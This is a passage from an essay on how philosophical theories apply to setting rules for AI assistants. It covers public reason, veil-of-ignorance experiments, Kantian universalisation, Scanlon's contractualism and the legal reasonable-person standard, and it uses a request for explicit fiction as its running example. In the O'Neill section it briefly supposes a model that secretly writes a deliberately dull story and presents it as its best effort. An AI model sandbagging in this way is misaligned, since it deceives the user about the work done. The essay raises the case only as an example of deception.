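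A defender of the "helpful, honest, harmless" formula could reply that nearly everyone has reason to want an honest assistant, so a fair process might well produce the same three words. Gabriel and Keeling could agree, but the words would then get their authority from that process, and people would have to use the same process to decide what counts as harm.

The argument depends most on its fifth step, because people also disagree about which processes are fair. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses who should write the rules that settle everyone's claims. It argues by analogy with democracy that principles should come from fair social deliberation and have people's active endorsement. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, propose centring the search for principles on impartial deliberation. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* uses the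 philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and defends adding some randomness to algorithmic decisions. If Ana's claim were twice as strong as Ben's, a lottery could apply this idea by giving her a two-thirds chance of getting her rule, whereas a majority vote would give her stronger claim no extra weight.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, doubt that current methods count as fair processes. They compare a good process to an election, which gives the losers a political reason to accept a result they still think is wrong. They argue that training on human ratings doesn't meet this standard, because raters don't know what policy the model will learn from them and the method treats their disagreements as noise.

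They extend the criticism to constitutions written by the public. In their example, citizens deliberate and vote on principles for a system that advises judges on sentencing, and one principle puts the common good above individual preferences. After training, the system recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences. The citizens chose the principle, but they couldn't have foreseen how the trained system would apply it, and they can't fully tell afterwards how it reached its policy. A vote on explicit fiction would face the same problem if the trained model then refused to write ordinary love scenes.

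Schuster and Kilov may be asking too much of a process, since by their own account it needs to give each person only some good reason to accept it, even if that person also has good reasons against it. Ben might have some reason to accept almost any method that consults the public and costs little. But their point about training holds whichever method people use to choose the principles, because citizens who approve the principles have not yet approved the model trained on them.

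It also matters whether anyone asks the people affected. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justification that someone works out alone and justification addressed to people who can respond. A developer who fills in Ana's, Cal's and Ben's rankings without asking them is doing the first. Language models could simulate these people's views, but according to the paper, such simulations still fall short of the standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

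### Choosing without knowing your position

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment, but researchers can imitate part of it. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five online studies with 2,508 participants, 2,101 of whom remained after the researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or harvest as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with the densest fields. In one condition, participants learned which field was theirs only after choosing, while in the control condition they knew beforehand.

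After the round, the researchers assigned each participant a field at random and asked which principle they would choose next time. The researchers were most interested in participants whose original principle had helped them but would now leave them out, because those participants had a selfish motive to switch.

| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off, veil against control | Odds ratio for keeping the choice despite a motive to switch |
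|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with avatars | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference | No significant difference |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the control group chose to help the worst-off, about 72% of those behind the veil would do so. The first study's estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

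In study 2, choosing behind the veil made people more likely to keep their chosen principle only when that principle favoured the worst-off. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain by switching, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a motive to switch, the figures were 29% and 33%.

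Participants' attitudes to risk predicted their choices behind the veil poorly, which is evidence against the explanation that they were simply insuring themselves against a bad field. On a measure of explained variation, risk attitudes scored 6.5% in the first study, political orientation 2.5% or less, and mentions of fairness 51.2%. The fairness figure needs some caution because participants explained their choice after making it, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to call that fair.

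The findings are encouraging for anyone who wants a process that draws out fair-minded choices, but they are weaker evidence of how firmly people hold to those choices, because the second round was hypothetical and participants lost nothing by keeping a principle. The effect on choices also depended on wording, and disappeared when the principles had neutral labels. Participants had only two principles to choose from, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing others, such as a guaranteed minimum combined with the largest possible total.

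For contested behaviours, the experiment's main limitation is that everyone in the game wanted trees. The veil hid which field people would get, but they had no moral disagreement about harvesting. Rawls's veil also hides people's religion and their idea of a good life, which are what Ana and Ben disagree about, and an experimenter can't make Ben forget his faith.

Even a perfect veil might not settle their dispute over whether to add up benefits or protect whoever does worst. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody should choose whatever has the highest average benefit, while Rawls expected people to protect the worst-off. Given the benefits invented earlier for 100 annotators, Harsanyi's chooser would take the explicit story and Rawls's would take the toned-down one.

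A later project, Neuman's *Justice After Identity* (2026), tries to get around the limits of human imagination by comparing how people and language models judge classic moral dilemmas, varying the identities of those involved and applying Rawlsian constraints. Neuman observes that a rich person told to forget being rich still has a lifetime of experience as a rich person, whereas a model has no class, race or childhood to forget. He also warns that a model might only average the opinions in its training text or repeat the language that training rewarded. This risk is especially serious when a developer is deciding on its own rules. If the developer trained its model to tone down sexual content, the model's supposedly impartial verdict on Ana's request might only reflect that training.

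### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls's idea of public reason requires rules that reasonable people could accept, even if not everybody will. He considered people reasonable if they are willing to live on fair terms with others and recognise the burdens of judgement. Schuster and Kilov similarly call a moral disagreement reasonable when the worldviews behind it are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as freedom of thought and tolerance.

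Critics suspect that reasonable people agree on liberal rules only because this definition requires them to be liberals. Neuman mentions the political theorist Iris Marion Young's related complaint that ideals of impartiality can let a dominant group present its own standpoint as everyone's.

Quong accepts the narrow definition. He sees public reason as a way for people who already accept freedom and equality to work out what they can justify to one another, and doesn't claim it will convert anybody else. People outside that group keep their rights, but their rejection doesn't defeat a rule. Ben would still count if he recognises that honest people can differ about sex, though on Quong's view his purely religious objection would carry no weight. He wouldn't count if he thinks everyone who disagrees with him is wicked and should have no say.

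If a company has users in nearly every country, the narrow definition of "reasonable" excludes a great many of them. Gaus includes more of them, but this also gives more people a veto. In his procedure, each added person can eliminate rules but can't restore any, so the set of eligible rules can only shrink. For almost any proposed rule, at least one thoughtful person among a hundred million users would probably prefer having no rule.

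### Whether the view meets its own standard

Public reason is the principle that shared rules need reasons all reasonable people can accept. Some reasonable people reject this principle, including many who think laws should promote good lives even when people disagree about what a good life is. The principle therefore seems to fail if it applies to itself, and if it doesn't, its defenders need to explain why. The philosopher Steven Wall pressed this objection in 2002.

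David Estlund, a theorist of democracy, answers by including acceptance of the principle in the definition of who counts. Nobody who counts can then reject it, so the principle passes its own test. The reply is consistent, but supporters of a quite different principle could protect theirs in the same way, so Estlund needs a further argument for defining the group this way.

Charles Larmore gives that sort of argument. He treats the principle as an expression of respect for persons, who can think for themselves and whom others should not simply push around. On his account, respect is the moral reason for seeking public justification, and it doesn't itself depend on everyone's agreement. This seems the better reply, but a developer who uses it must admit to relying on one moral commitment that some users reject. The developer can't claim that its procedure is completely neutral, although it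 can still say that the procedure assumes far less than a full theory of sexual ethics would.

### When shared reasons run out

Ana and Cal may agree that adults' freedom and children's safety both matter and still disagree about how accurate an age check has to be. They share no principle that determines how many misclassified teenagers, or misclassified adults, would be too many. Critics of the consensus view argue that it leaves most hard questions unresolved in this way, because it excludes people's deeper convictions and keeps only a few broad values.

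Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed about what these words mean and how to apply them. For example, people can agree that AI should be fair but disagree about whether fairness concerns only how a system makes decisions or also who ends up better off.

In the joint abstract on their theory, Gabriel and Keeling write that fair processes can generate a complete set of principles. In the abstract of his 2025 talk, Gabriel claims only that such processes can generate a fuller set, a claim that is much easier to defend.

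Quong's reply makes incompleteness less damaging. He separates disagreements in which people share no premises from those in which they accept the same kinds of reasons but weigh them differently. Ana and Cal's dispute about accuracy is the second kind. Each can see that the other's position rests on a reason both accept, so whoever loses a vote has still received a public justification. For explicit fiction, public reason would rule out both a ban based on sin and unrestricted access that ignores children. Voters would then choose among a range of age checks and perhaps a temporary ban while researchers study emotional reliance.

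Public reason narrows the list of possible rules, which is useful but less than a developer might hope for. Choosing among the remaining rules depends on voting methods whose results can change with the options on the ballot.

### A company's product

Rawls asked for public reasons only on constitutional questions and the basic structure of society, meaning the main institutions that assign rights and shape people's prospects. Churches, universities and clubs may run themselves on their own reasons. A religious publisher can decline to print erotica on the grounds that it is sinful, and owes Ana no further explanation. An AI company might claim the same freedom.

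The strength of that claim depends on what counts as part of the basic structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some philosophers include only institutions that can use legal force, which excludes private corporations. Others decide by how profoundly an institution affects people's lives.

In his 2022 essay, Gabriel argues that private goals alone can't justify using AI to help decide matters such as who gets bail, credit, housing or welfare. He says developers owe the public a rationale it can examine, testing before release and explanations in plain language. Schuster and Kilov add that AI operating on a large enough scale becomes a form of governance, whoever owns it.

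None of this applies very easily to Ana's story. Losing access to one assistant's erotica doesn't affect her life chances, and she can look for another assistant. The case for public reason is stronger where a general assistant gives hundreds of millions of people information about elections, and where a few companies follow the same rule, so users gain little by switching. A developer could therefore owe public reasons for its rules on political content but have more freedom over explicit fiction.

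Schuster and Kilov suggest a standard that a company could meet without holding an election. They argue that people accept many decisions by unelected officials and car designers because elected institutions oversee those decisions and the people making them can give reasonable justifications that others can contest. If OpenAI told Ana that it had delayed an adult mode because its age prediction still misclassifies some teenagers as adults, she could ask for the error rate and argue about it. An explanation that investors were nervous about a scandal, even if true, would not give her a justification to contest.

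## Kantian tests: rules that everyone could will or could not reject

Two companies could refuse Ana's request in the same words, one because its age check still lets children through and the other because it wants to look more respectable than its rivals. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, would have judged the two refusals separately, because in his ethics whether someone may do something depends on their maxim, the principle on which they act. A maxim states the act, the circumstances and the purpose.

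Kant's test for maxims comes from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In the translation that Olson quotes in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), people should act "only in accordance with that maxim" through which they "can at the same time will that it should become a universal law". The word "can" refers to consistency, so someone who would enjoy living among liars still fails the test if they can't consistently will both that world and their own lie.

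### The lying promise, step by step

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay, although he knows he won't. The test has four steps:

1. Write down the maxim: "When I need money, I will promise to repay a loan, knowing that I won't, in order to get the money."
2. Imagine that everyone who needs money does the same, and that everybody knows it.
3. Check whether a person could still act on the maxim in that world and achieve its purpose. Nobody would lend on the strength of such a promise, so the man has to will both that his promise gets him money and that promises like his get nobody any. Kantians call this a contradiction in conception.
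4. If the maxim passes step 3, check whether a rational person could will the imagined world as a whole. A failure here is a contradiction in the will.

The lying promise fails at step 3. Kant's example for step 4 is a comfortable man who decides never to help anyone. A world where nobody helps others could exist, but everybody has purposes they can't achieve alone, so by willing that world he would give up help he needs for his own purposes. Kant concluded that people have a strict duty not to make lying promises and a looser duty to help others, which leaves them some choice about whom to help and how much.

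Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction step 3 involves, and Olson describes three readings. On the logical reading, promising would die out if everyone made lying promises, so nobody could make one. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with a natural purpose, such as happiness. On the practical reading, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defended, the act would stop working as a means to its purpose. The practical reading works better for violence. Murder would still be possible in a world of murderers, but a woman who kills a rival for a job can't hold the job securely if the next candidate will kill her for it.

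### Two maxims for one story

Suppose the maxim behind permitting Ana's story is "When an adult asks for an explicit story about invented, consenting adults, I will write it, so that they have the story they want." If everyone who could write such stories did so on request, adults would still get their stories, so there is no contradiction in conception. There doesn't seem to be a contradiction in the will either. Nobody needs a world without explicit fiction to achieve their purposes in the way that everybody needs some help from others. Ben would dislike a world where everyone followed this maxim, but he could still pursue his purposes in it.

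The maxim behind refusing might be "When someone asks for an explicit story, I will offer a suggestive one instead, so that my service suits a general audience." This maxim passes too. If every service followed it, each would still suit a general audience. Ana would have to write her own story, but the duty to help leaves people room to decline particular requests.

Kant's formula therefore allows a developer to grant the permission or withhold it. Granting it would be a duty only if withholding it failed the test. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, reports a stronger objection from the philosopher Thomas Powers, that the formula only identifies wrong acts and can't show that any act is obligatory or permissible. Treating every maxim that passes the test as permissible does assume that no other part of morality rules it out.

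Kant would probably have sided with Ben. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he condemned sexual pleasure sought apart from reproduction, which he took to be the natural purpose of sex. Someone who accepts that purpose could use the teleological reading to reject Ana's story, but the argument would depend on a claim about nature that Ana has no reason to accept.

### How the description changes the verdict

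The man who needs money could try to save his maxim by adding details. "When I need exactly 312 dollars on a wet Tuesday in October, I will promise falsely" seems to pass, because so few people would act on it that lenders would still trust promises. A maxim can also be too broad. "I will write any sexual material that anyone asks for" covers requests from children and stories about real people who never agreed to appear. Few people could consistently will that strangers may put them in such stories, so this maxim might fail even though the narrower one about Ana's story passes.

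One remedy is to hold people to the principle they actually act on. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, require that principle to state the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the act. If a thief steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it, his maxim is about items on display in a shop, because he doesn't care that this one is a watch. A developer can examine its own rule in the same way. Its maxim should mention the user's age if it would refuse the same request from a teenager, but should leave out the story's setting if it would treat a story set on a train the same as one set in a hotel.

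Even an honest description can lead to a strange result. "I will refuse explicit requests in order to look more respectable than my rivals" fails at step 3, because if every service refused, none would look more respectable than the others. But "I will play tennis on Sunday mornings because the neighbours are at church and the courts are empty", a stock example in debates about Kant, fails for the same reason, and most people see nothing wrong with it. Failing step 3 is more worrying when the agent exploits other people's restraint, as the man with the lying promise exploits their honesty.

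### Whose maxim it is

When a model answers a request, the maxim could belong to the user, the model or the developer. Ana asks for a story because she wants to read one, and her maxim passes easily. The maxim of a 15-year-old who claims to be an adult fails for the same reason as the lying promise. If every teenager made this claim, it would prove nothing and services would stop accepting it.

It is less clear that a model has maxims at all, because Kant thought acting on principles requires a rational will. Sanwoolu, a doctoral candidate in philosophy, replies in *Kantian deontology for AI* that developers can align AI with Kant's principles without making it a moral agent in Kant's sense. According to the University of Kansas article *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the neural networks behind current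 language models, can do the equivalent of practical judgement and so form maxims. This would help with step 1, but the maxim a model writes down may not describe the process that produced its answer.

The developer is the clearest candidate for the agent, because it has purposes, chooses the rule and can change it. Kim and colleagues similarly treat the designer of a self-driving ambulance's software as the agent. On this approach, a developer's real reasons matter as much as its rule. A company that said it was delaying an adult mode to protect children, when it was really worried about investors, would fail the test, because nobody would believe such explanations if every company made them up.

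### One policy in every conversation

When most people universalise a rule, they only imagine everyone following it. A novelist who writes a sex scene, for example, doesn't cause other novelists to write one. But when a developer changes a rule, it changes what its model does in every conversation the rule covers, so the world in step 2 is close to the one the developer is about to create.

This matters more for political writing than for Ana's story. Suppose a model will write to a legislator in any user's name, so that the user's opinion carries weight. One long, careful letter may work because the legislator assumes its author cares deeply. If everyone with an opinion can send such a letter without effort, legislators may stop treating letters as a sign of conviction, and the maxim defeats its own purpose. A developer could ask legislators' staff whether this is happening. Explicit fiction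 doesn't have this problem, because Ana's story is worth no less to her if other people have theirs.

The match with Kant's test isn't exact. A universal law would apply to everyone, while a developer controls only its own models. And when a rule does take effect everywhere, the results of everyone following it are its actual consequences, so a consequentialist would study the same facts as a Kantian. But the Kantian would object that letter-writing on this scale defeats its own purpose, while the consequentialist would weigh that drawback against what users gain.

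### Principles that everyone could adopt

O'Neill developed her own version of Kant's test, most fully in *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996). She asks which principles everyone could adopt, whether or not they would want to. A principle of injuring others fails because, if everyone tried to live by it, some would succeed and their victims could no longer act on it. Deception and coercion also fail because a victim can't share in a plan that depends on keeping them ignorant or giving them no choice.

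Everyone could adopt either a principle of writing explicit fiction for adults or a principle of declining to. O'Neill's test therefore allows a model to do either, but it restricts how the model may refuse. A model that deliberately wrote Ana a dull story and presented it as its best effort would deceive her. If it refused openly, she would know to look elsewhere.

Arthur Ripstein starts instead from Kant's political philosophy. In *Force and Freedom* (2009), he interprets freedom as independence, or not being subject to anyone else's choices. Each person has a right to as much of this freedom as everyone else can have under the same law. The right covers people's bodies and property but not their wishes about how others live. Ana doesn't interfere with Ben's body or property by reading a story, so his distress doesn't entitle him to stop her. She has no right to use the company's computers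 either, so on this view the company may refuse her request.

Public law is needed because people can disagree in good faith about where one person's freedom ends, such as how closely a character may resemble a real person or what counts as proof of age. If a company settled such questions for everybody, it would subject other people to its own choice, however sensible its answer. Ripstein follows Kant in holding that only public institutions acting in everyone's name can settle these questions. A developer could then choose what to offer within the law, but a legislature should decide what rights people have over their likeness.

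### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. A person can reasonably reject a principle if others' objections to some alternative are all weaker than that person's objection to the principle.

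Scanlon counts only objections based on how a principle would affect someone's life. Ben can object to living among practices he finds degrading, but "explicit fiction is sinful" is not by itself an objection on anyone's behalf. Ana can object to a ban because she would lose the story and someone else would decide what she may read. Cal, the worried parent, may have the strongest objection to allowing explicit fiction, because a child could get past the age check.

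Scanlon compares these objections one person at a time. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. The station can rescue him at once, which would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, or wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thinks it should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. In his view, the station owes each person a justification, and it can't justify an hour of pain to Jones by citing the viewers' total enjoyment, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. This is why Scanlon opposes adding up benefits across people, as a willingness-to-pay rule does.

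The invented benefits for 100 annotators show how much this matters. The table below measures a person's objection to an answer by the benefit they lose compared with the answer that is best for them. This is a simplification, because Scanlon doesn't put numbers on reasons, and he also lets it matter whether a person is already badly off.

| | Loss to each of the 55 | Loss to each of the 45 | Largest individual loss |
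|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit story | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toned-down story | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Refusal | 9 | 3 | 9 |

The explicit story wins narrowly, because the strongest objection to it is weaker than the strongest objection to either alternative. If the first group had only 10 members and the second had 90, the average benefit of the explicit story would drop from 5.95 to 1.9, compared with 5.8 for the toned-down story. But the individual losses would be the same, so the explicit story would still win. Many people find this hard to accept when the objections on each side are almost equally strong.

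Scanlon does let the number of people matter when their objections are equally strong. If a lifeboat can reach either one person or two, and the crew ignores the numbers, the second of the two could complain that their presence made no difference. Critics reply that numbers should also matter when objections are nearly equal, as the objections in the table are.

Risk causes another difficulty. Suppose a permission has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming each of 100 million users. Some of Scanlon's followers would discount each person's objection by the probability of harm, which leaves 100 million very weak objections. Others would consider the roughly 100 people who will actually be harmed, each of whom has a grave objection. On the second view, someone could reject almost any rule for a widely used model. They could even reject a rule that the model must refuse, if refusing would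 seriously harm a few users. The first view seems more workable, although it gives those 100 people less weight than they might think they deserve.

### Parfit's attempt to join the two

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that Kant's followers and Scanlon's were converging on the same conclusion. He revised Kant's formula to say that everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. This avoids the problem of how to describe a single agent's maxim, because the test is whether each person has sufficient reason to choose the principles for everyone.

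Parfit then argued that this formula leads to Scanlon's. Suppose there is only one set of principles that everyone could rationally will. Then, for every alternative, at least one person couldn't rationally will it and has a strong objection to it. Nobody has an equally strong objection to the principles that everyone could will, so nobody could reasonably reject them. Parfit also argued that these would be the principles whose acceptance makes things go best.

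Scanlon resisted the last step because principles that make things go best might burden a few people heavily to give many people small benefits. Parfit thought Scanlon should stop comparing objections one person at a time. Ana's story raises an earlier problem for Parfit's argument, which has no single set of principles to start from if everyone could rationally will either a permission or a refusal.

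### Putting Kant into logic

Some researchers have tried to write Kant's test precisely enough for a machine to use. Kim and colleagues state it as

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

Here C stands for the agent's reasons and A for the act, and ⇒ₓ means that person x takes those reasons to justify that act. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that". An act passes if the agent can rationally believe that everyone could act this way for these reasons while the reasons still hold for the agent. The watch theft fails because one of the thief's reasons is that he can get away with it, and shops would improve their security if everyone stole for that reason. Using an ambulance's siren on every trip just to arrive sooner also fails, because drivers would learn to ignore sirens if every ambulance did this.

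Kim and colleagues take the formula from ethics and have researchers find out whether it holds in a given case, for instance by asking shopkeepers how they would respond to widespread theft. They add a principle of respect for other people's autonomy, and tell the agent to choose the act that produces the most total utility among those that pass. Permitting and refusing Ana's story both seem to pass the Kantian test, so adding up benefits would probably decide the matter. Kim and colleagues also mention an alternative, maximising the benefit to whoever does worst, which would favour the toned-down story on the invented figures.

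McDonald objects that Kim and colleagues test only for contradictions in conception, so a plan to ignore people in need would pass. He also thinks the autonomy principle forbids too much, because it rules out plans that conflict with someone else's. If two guests want the last slice of brie, whoever takes it thwarts the other but does nothing wrong.

McDonald mainly proposes giving more weight to another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating a person merely as a means. He imagines a society that lets self-driving cars swerve into a smaller group of pedestrians to save the people inside. Everyone could agree to this, and it might save lives overall, but he thinks it uses the pedestrians as mere means. That is debatable, because the passengers would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. Still, the difficulty of the case supports his broader point that recognising a "mere means" takes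 moral judgement, which neither logic nor object recognition provides. In 2022 he also doubted that machines could imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan. Language models can now describe such worlds fluently, though this doesn't show that they judge them well.

Olson's system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), fills the first gap by testing for both kinds of contradiction. It represents a maxim as an act done for a purpose, then replaces the names with variables. "Karli makes Jan a false promise to get money for travel" becomes "everyone who wills to have money for travel makes somebody a false promise". Given some background facts, Karli's maxim is permissible if she can will both it and this law without contradiction.

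The proof about never helping assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without some help. If everyone who wants leisure refuses to help, Karli gets no help and doesn't survive. But she has to be alive to will anything, so she wills both that she is alive and that she isn't.

The proofs are only as reliable as their factual assumptions. In the promise example, Olson assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever breaks one. In practice, lending continues despite many defaults, and Olson accepts that the logic needs a way to express "few" and "most". The logic also has an odd account of obligation. Olson derives that Karli must help someone in order to have leisure time, which is not the motive Kant had in mind.

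FULL leaves circumstances out of maxims so that people can't tailor their maxims. For explicit fiction, the difference between an adult and a child would then have to go into the description of the act. Olson acknowledges that a true but unhelpful description, such as calling a murder "destroying a collection of cells", could let a wrong act pass the test, and that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement. FULL makes the reasoning after step 1 easier to check, but Ana and Ben mostly disagree about step 1.

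### How people use "What if everybody did that?"

People who have never read Kant ask "What if everyone did that?" about littering or skipping an election. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied whether this question affects people's moral judgements. In the main example, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and one of them, John, is considering a more powerful hook. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. In both versions of the story, John knows that nobody else will use the hook. In one, nobody else wants to, while in the other, all 19 would like to but hold back because they worry about the fish.

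John's act has the same consequences in both versions, so someone who considers only consequences should give the same answer. Many participants didn't.

| What varied | Share who accepted the act |
|---|---|
| Nobody else wants the hook / everybody else does | 76% / 44% |
| Any number can use the hook safely / too many users would wipe out the fish | 93% / 51% |
| John runs a tour boat: nobody else wants the new motor oil / everybody else does | 71% / 42% |

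Levine and colleagues model these judgements with

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)),

where n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(n) is everyone's total welfare if n people act. The number τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β captures a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. The model uses the number who would act if free because "What if everyone did that?", taken literally, would make it wrong to be a dentist. This suits permissions well. A permission to write explicit fiction leaves everyone free to ask for it, but most people's assistants would go on writing emails.

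The tour boat story shows how this way of thinking differs from Kant's. John's new motor oil would kill the fish if everyone used it, but he sells boat trips, so he could still achieve his purpose. In a separate group that read the story, 90% thought he would be at least as likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil. His maxim therefore seems to pass step 3, yet far fewer people accepted his act when others wanted the oil too. They seem to have cared about everyone's welfare, not about whether John's plan undermined itself.

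Only a minority reasoned this way. In a later study that varied the number of interested people, 55% always accepted John's act, 18% always rejected it, and 27% changed their answers. The researchers excluded half of the 700 people they recruited for that study for failing control questions. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker version of the pattern. Of 180 who judged two stories, 14% changed their answer in the predicted direction and 6% in the opposite one.

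The experiments also involve a resource that everyone wants to protect, so they are more relevant to the legislators' trust in letters, which large numbers of AI-written letters could erode, than to explicit fiction, where people disagree about whether the stories do any harm.

### Approximating an agreement

Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, fit universalising into a wider theory of moral thinking, in which people try to act on the agreement everyone affected would reach with unlimited time and information, but use quicker methods when working that out would take too much time or effort. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose building AI systems that do the same. A system can have the people concerned negotiate, which takes the most time and effort, or it can simulate the negotiation,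 universalise a rule, or apply an existing rule.

One way to choose between methods is to pick the method m that maximises

E[∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)],

where xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δuᵢ is what person i gains from it compared with no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. The gains are multiplied together, as in the Nash product. Suppose a written rule has an expected product of 20 and costs 1, while simulating a negotiation has an expected product of 26 and costs 10. The rule wins by 19 to 16. For an unusual request that the rule fits badly, its product might fall to 8, and then the simulation would be worth its cost.

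Unlike the Nash product alone, this formula can rank the options differently when the units change. Doubling one person's numbers raises the products from 20 and 26 to 40 and 52, so the simulation now scores higher, 42 to 39. The developer would need a common scale for everyone's benefits and the cost of computing.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues assume that self-interested people join an agreement because each expects to gain, though they mention Scanlon's standard as an alternative. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar raise a deeper objection in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*. They argue that the original theory conflates contractarianism, which bases rules on what self-interested people would bargain for, with contractualism such as Scanlon's, which bases them on what people could justify to one another. They think that bargaining needs independent standards of fairness, especially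 when the parties are unequal. Replying to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues say that this criticism helped to clarify the theory's limits and that they have revised it.

Gabriel and Franklin, who helped write the proposal for AI, would replace bargaining with impartial deliberation. They suggest that such deliberation could guide a model's quick judgements as well as the choice of principles. The change would matter most to people with little bargaining power. A business that can easily switch to another developer could hold out for the rule it prefers, while a user who depends on one free assistant would have to accept whatever rule was offered. Neither fact would strengthen anyone's objection in an impartial deliberation.

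## The reasonable person and the role of an assistant as standards

Impartial deliberation takes time, and people often have to act before it has taken place. In many kinds of cases, courts later judge their conduct by comparing it with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Anyone who wants a common standard for AI models can therefore look to this one, which judges and juries already use.

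In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned the neighbour's property. The man argued in court that he wasn't intelligent enough to have foreseen this, but the court made him pay because a reasonable person would have taken precautions.

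Lawyers call the standard objective because it is the same for the foolish and the clever, although there are exceptions, such as for children. Private intentions don't excuse people either. In 1907 a Missouri court held a company to a contract that its president said he had never meant to make. He had told a worried employee, "go ahead, you're all right", and a reasonable listener would have taken that as a promise to renew the man's contract.

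### How a jury decides without a formula

A speed limit of 25 miles per hour is a rule that anyone with a speedometer can apply, while a ban on driving too fast for the weather is a standard, which requires someone to judge what was too fast that day. In a negligence case, jurors decide whether the defendant failed to take a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken. They rely on their own experience of driving, storing hay or running a business, within limits set by earlier court decisions.

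The best-known attempt at a formula comes from Learned Hand, an American judge, who wrote in 1947 that a person is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Economists like the formula because it explains many verdicts, but juries rarely see figures for any of the three. Judges have resisted numbers elsewhere too. In 1983 the Nevada Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the trial judge had told jurors that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. It called the concept "inherently qualitative".

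### Holding a model to the standard

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes that researchers make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal and test models for it. Most tests count a model's mistakes. Rane wants researchers to study the kinds of mistakes a model makes, because people can anticipate and work around an error that a sensible human might make, but not a bizarre one.

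Under this proposal, a developer couldn't excuse harm by saying that models are unpredictable. Rane cites a 1949 case in which a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A gasoline-soaked rat ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because anybody could have foreseen an explosion, even though nobody could have foreseen that a rat would cause it. Similarly, developers who know that their models sometimes behave erratically should guard against harm even when they can't predict what form it will take.

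The standard suits much of the dispute about explicit fiction. Suppose a better age check would cost 50 cents per account and reduce the chance of a child getting explicit stories by one in a thousand. If people put that harm at 2,000 dollars, the check would prevent an expected loss of 2 dollars per account, so a reasonable developer would use it. These numbers are invented, but Ana and Cal, the worried parent, could argue about the real ones.

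Ben's religious objection is different, because no precaution would satisfy it. He objects to the assistant writing the story at all. Ana doesn't count this as a loss, so she would set L at zero, while Ben would set it high enough to justify a ban. They can't use Hand's formula to settle who is right, because it works only once people agree on what counts as a loss. People usually do agree in negligence cases, which mostly involve harms that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as burned buildings and broken bones.

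American judges have applied the reasonable person standard to sexual material, but disagreed about whether it could work. *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) concerned how jurors should decide whether an allegedly obscene work has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Supreme Court's majority held that they should ask whether a reasonable person would find such value in it, rather than whether an ordinary member of the local community would. Justice Stevens objected that this assumes all reasonable people would agree, when some would find value in a work and others would not. Justice Scalia voted with the majority but doubted that anyone could assess literary value objectively.

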